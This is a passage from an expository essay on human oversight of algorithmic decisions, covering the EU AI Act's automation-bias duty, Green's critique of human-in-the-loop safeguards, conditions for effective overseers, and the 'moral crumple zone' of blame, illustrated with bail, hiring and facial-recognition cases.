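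Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under Article 14(4)(b), the provider must enable the people overseeing a system to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output (automation bias). Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but doesn't mention automation bias.

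These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amending law, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

The Act also doesn't explain how providers should make people aware of automation bias, and the technical standards meant to fill such gaps had not appeared when Laux and Ruschemeier wrote in 2025. They fear that providers will only print a notice, which they argue would not be enough because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They want the standards to refer to the latest research on automation bias.

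The provider bears this duty but controls only some of the causes of automation bias. It designs the screen and writes the instructions, while the deployer decides how many cases each person handles, how much training they get and what happens to them after a mistake. If a bank gives a loan officer two minutes per application, a notice on the screen won't give her more time to check the score. Laux and Ruschemeier think Article 26(2) can plausibly be read as giving deployers a duty concerning automation bias too, as far as they control its causes.

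The Act names only one psychological bias, automation bias, and does not warn about algorithm aversion. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers, to protect human autonomy, may have preferred people to wrongly reject a machine's advice rather than wrongly accept it. This could encourage providers to design systems that people override too often. The extra errors would then harm the deployer and people such as a loan applicant whom the score would have approved but the loan officer refused.

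A provider may decide for itself that a system on the sensitive list is not high-risk, for instance because it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review. The duty to make people aware of automation bias would then not apply, even though the system can have a large, unintended influence if people rely on it too much.

### Proving that someone relied too much

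Suppose a bank's score wrongly rates an applicant as likely to default, and a loan officer refuses the loan. The officer may have accepted the score without thinking, or she may have read the file carefully and reached the same conclusion, and one decision can't show which. Laux and Ruschemeier note that psychologists usually establish a bias from many decisions, mostly in experiments, and that recreating a workplace for a lawsuit would probably cost too much.

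They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses who review working conditions. An expert might find from the time stamps that the officer handled each application in 20 seconds. That would be good evidence that she wasn't checking the score, though it would not prove that she would have decided differently if she had. A record of the estimate she made before seeing the score would be better evidence, because it would show whether she changed her mind.

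A court also has to know what the right decision would have been. In a hiring example from Laux and Ruschemeier, a provider treats a selection as unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the employer interviews four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the selection fails the provider's test. The person overseeing it may still think it is fair. EU discrimination law has relied less on statistics than on context and judges' intuition.

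She would have good reason to hesitate over such small numbers. If the employer drew seven of the twenty names at random, women would get three places or fewer half the time and men would the other half, so every draw would fail the test for one group or the other. The fact that she accepted the system's list therefore doesn't show that she relied on it too much, or that she judged it correctly.

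Over-reliance is even harder to measure in court proceedings, because only another legal procedure can establish whether a judge's decision was correct. A county could measure over-reliance on predictions of missed court dates, since those are recorded, but it has no comparable record of whether a sentence was too long.

### Green's case against relying on the person

Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world that called for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasised human discretion, including the *Loomis* ruling and other documents on American risk scores. The remaining seven required human input to be "meaningful", which generally meant that people should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and weigh all the relevant information themselves. His argument runs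 as follows:

1. Governments permit risky algorithms on the assumption that people will correct their errors and biases.
2. Most evidence suggests that people can't do this reliably.
3. So the policies don't provide the protection they promise.
4. The promise still makes officials and the public more willing to accept faulty algorithms.
5. When something goes wrong, it also lets agencies and suppliers blame the person using the algorithm.

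For the second step, Green cites evidence that people's overrides usually make predictions worse, that explanations can increase trust in wrong advice, and that automation bias persists after training. The evidence on overrides is more mixed, since some professionals have used their discretion well. But the weaker claim that nobody can assume good oversight without checking is enough for the argument, and the difference between Dane County and the mid-Atlantic city supports it.

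The fourth and fifth steps concern politics more than psychology. Green's example is an algorithm that Austria's employment service used to help decide what assistance to offer job seekers. The agency praised the algorithm's objectivity and precision, but told critics it was only a "second opinion" that staff would review. If staff follow a score because the agency has called it objective, their review adds little protection.

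Green thinks an algorithm should be improved or abandoned if officials would trust it only with frequent overrides. This is sensible where the formula makes many errors of a known kind. It is less convincing for "broken legs", which are rare but decisive facts, because no formula can include them all. Even if a score predicts well in most cases, someone might still need to notice the exceptions.

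Policymakers have continued to rely on human oversight since Green's article. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, writes that it is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI. He warns that it is easy to assume a person is exercising judgement just because they are part of the process.

### Evidence and approval first

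Green would make the agency prove its case before it uses an algorithm. It would first write a public report showing that the algorithm is acceptable in principle, trustworthy and suited to the decision. Some uses would be ruled out however accurate the algorithm was, and Green includes facial recognition by the police among them. For the rest, he suggests a starting point:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
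|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | A person decides, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | A person decides alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, wholly or mostly | A person decides, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

If people will use the algorithm, the report must also contain evidence that they can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. Green proposes laboratory experiments with lay people, then with practitioners, and continued monitoring after adoption. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report before the agency could go ahead. Green points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments can use surveillance technology only after a public discussion and approval by the council.

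Bail decisions require a lot of discretion, so a county would have to show that the PSA helps its judges. The Dane County trial would not have met this standard on accuracy, because the judge's error rate was the same with and without the score. The county also couldn't have claimed that the score reduced cash bail, since the judge set it about as often in both halves of the trial.

That trial required a judge to use the PSA in real cases, and laboratory experiments can't reproduce a hearing with lawyers and an affidavit. Green's sequence therefore needs an extra stage, in which the public approves a limited randomised trial and decides on wider use after seeing the results.

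Green's rule also requires proof that an algorithm works, but not that people decide well without it. In the mid-Atlantic city, about 90% of judges did worse than the score. Refusing a score until there is such proof could leave defendants with judges who would fail a similar test. Green replies that agencies have other reforms available, so rejecting an algorithm doesn't mean leaving things as they are. A county could apply the same standard to both by also measuring its judges' unaided decisions.

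Most voters will never face a bail hearing, so they may accept a tool that treats defendants unfairly. This is a reason to prohibit some uses even if the public approves of them.

### Does failure show that people cannot comply?

Behind the case against oversight duties is an old principle in ethics, "ought implies can": nobody has a duty to do what she is unable to do. Applied to risk scores, the reasoning goes:

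1. A judge has a duty to notice a score's errors only if she can.
2. In studies, people mostly fail to notice them.
3. So judges can't.
4. So judges have no such duty, and the law shouldn't depend on it.

The third step doesn't follow from the second. A study shows what people did under certain conditions, and someone who fails with no training, no record of the score's accuracy and two minutes per case might succeed with all three. What a failure shows depends on its cause:

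| Why the judge misses the error | Who can change this | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| She never learns how well the score predicts | the agency | the agency should collect and publish results |
| She has two minutes per case | the agency or the legislature | they should allow more time or stop relying on her checks |
| She doesn't read the file | the judge | she has failed in her duty |
| The error has no visible sign | nobody | she had no duty to catch it |

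In the first two rows, the judge may have no duty to catch the error under present conditions, but someone else has a duty to change those conditions. If the agency can't or won't change them, it shouldn't count her review as a safeguard. In the last row, better conditions wouldn't help, so the agency has to decide whether the score is accurate enough to use with its errors uncorrected.

Green accepts that research will probably improve oversight, but doubts that it can fix every flaw. He argues that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own, and that agencies adopt algorithms because algorithms predict better than people. Even so, a judge who is less accurate than the score can improve on it if she chooses her overrides well. Some checks are also much easier than predicting, such as noticing that a listed conviction belongs to someone else.

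Conditions can also make people worse overseers. Spatola reports from his own research that people relied more over time on systems that gave them direct answers, and became less able to detect even obvious errors. A short test before launch could therefore mislead, and he recommends testing people again after long exposure. An agency that hasn't improved the conditions can't conclude that its staff are incapable of oversight, or assume that they would succeed under better conditions.

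### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out the conditions more systematically. They define an overseer as effective if and only if she has all four of these:

- *Causal power*: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about the situation, including the risks and what she could do about them.
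- *Self-control*: she can choose an action and carry it out, which requires attention and a clear head.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risks, and has no conflicting aim that gets in the way.

A bail judge has causal power, since she may reject any recommendation. She has poor epistemic access if she never learns what happened to the people she released. A long list of short hearings can weaken her attention, and fear of blame can give her a reason to follow a recommendation she thinks is wrong. Giving her the final decision provides only causal power, and many of the policies in Green's survey provide little more.

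The four conditions can also conflict. Sterz and colleagues suggest that an overseer may be more attentive if she has to explain her decisions. But if she has to file a report only when she overrides the system, she may accept outputs she believes are wrong.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately left their definition open on how much knowledge or power is enough, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. Their conditions can therefore show what an overseer lacks, but a court couldn't use them to decide whether she had enough knowledge or power. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on design workshops, endorses the conditions and adds that satisfying, motivating work could make overseers more likely to have fitting intentions.

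In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) add that one person should not have to do all the overseeing. They divide oversight into three layers. In real-time oversight, someone checks individual outputs as they appear. In systemic oversight, developers or other specialists look for patterns across many cases and repair the system. In compliance oversight, officers enforce laws and contracts. They also list what each overseer needs, including information she can notice and interpret and a way to intervene in time.

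The faulty child-welfare scores in Allegheny County show why the layers matter. A screener could see that one family's record looked worse than its score suggested, but she was unlikely to discover that the system was feeding wrong inputs to the model. Someone comparing thousands of inputs with the county's records could have found the fault. With only the first layer, screeners would have had to correct the same fault again and again.

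The framework came from a seminar of specialists, who tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, filling in the template showed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. This suggests the template is useful for planning, but it doesn't show that organisations using it make fewer harmful errors. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, and they leave open what should happen where effective oversight isn't achievable.

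### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone", which Green and Chen used in their warning about responsibility. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the person closest to the failure may similarly absorb the blame, even if she had little control over its causes, and so protect the system and the organisations behind it.

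Green describes a case in Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a wrong match from a facial recognition system. The companies that produced the system immediately blamed its users. The police chief said the investigation had failed, not facial recognition, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet by the chief's own account, the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the chief and the companies were more responsible than the officers because they had chosen to introduce the system.

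The officers may still deserve some blame, even if their leaders chose a bad system. According to Green, the match was clearly incorrect and the officers could have investigated more thoroughly. Under the definition that Sterz and colleagues use, anyone who had causal power, epistemic access and self-control over the risk is responsible. Several people can meet those conditions at once, so an agency can't clear its leaders by proving that an officer made a mistake.

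The same test shows when blaming a judge would be unfair. Suppose a defendant's score counts another man's conviction, and the judge sets bail that the defendant can't pay. If she had a list of the inputs and he told her that the conviction wasn't his, she shares responsibility with whoever kept the records. If the screen showed only "5 out of 6" and nobody in the courtroom could see the inputs, she had no way to find the mistake. The people who kept the records and those who chose to hide the inputs would then be responsible.
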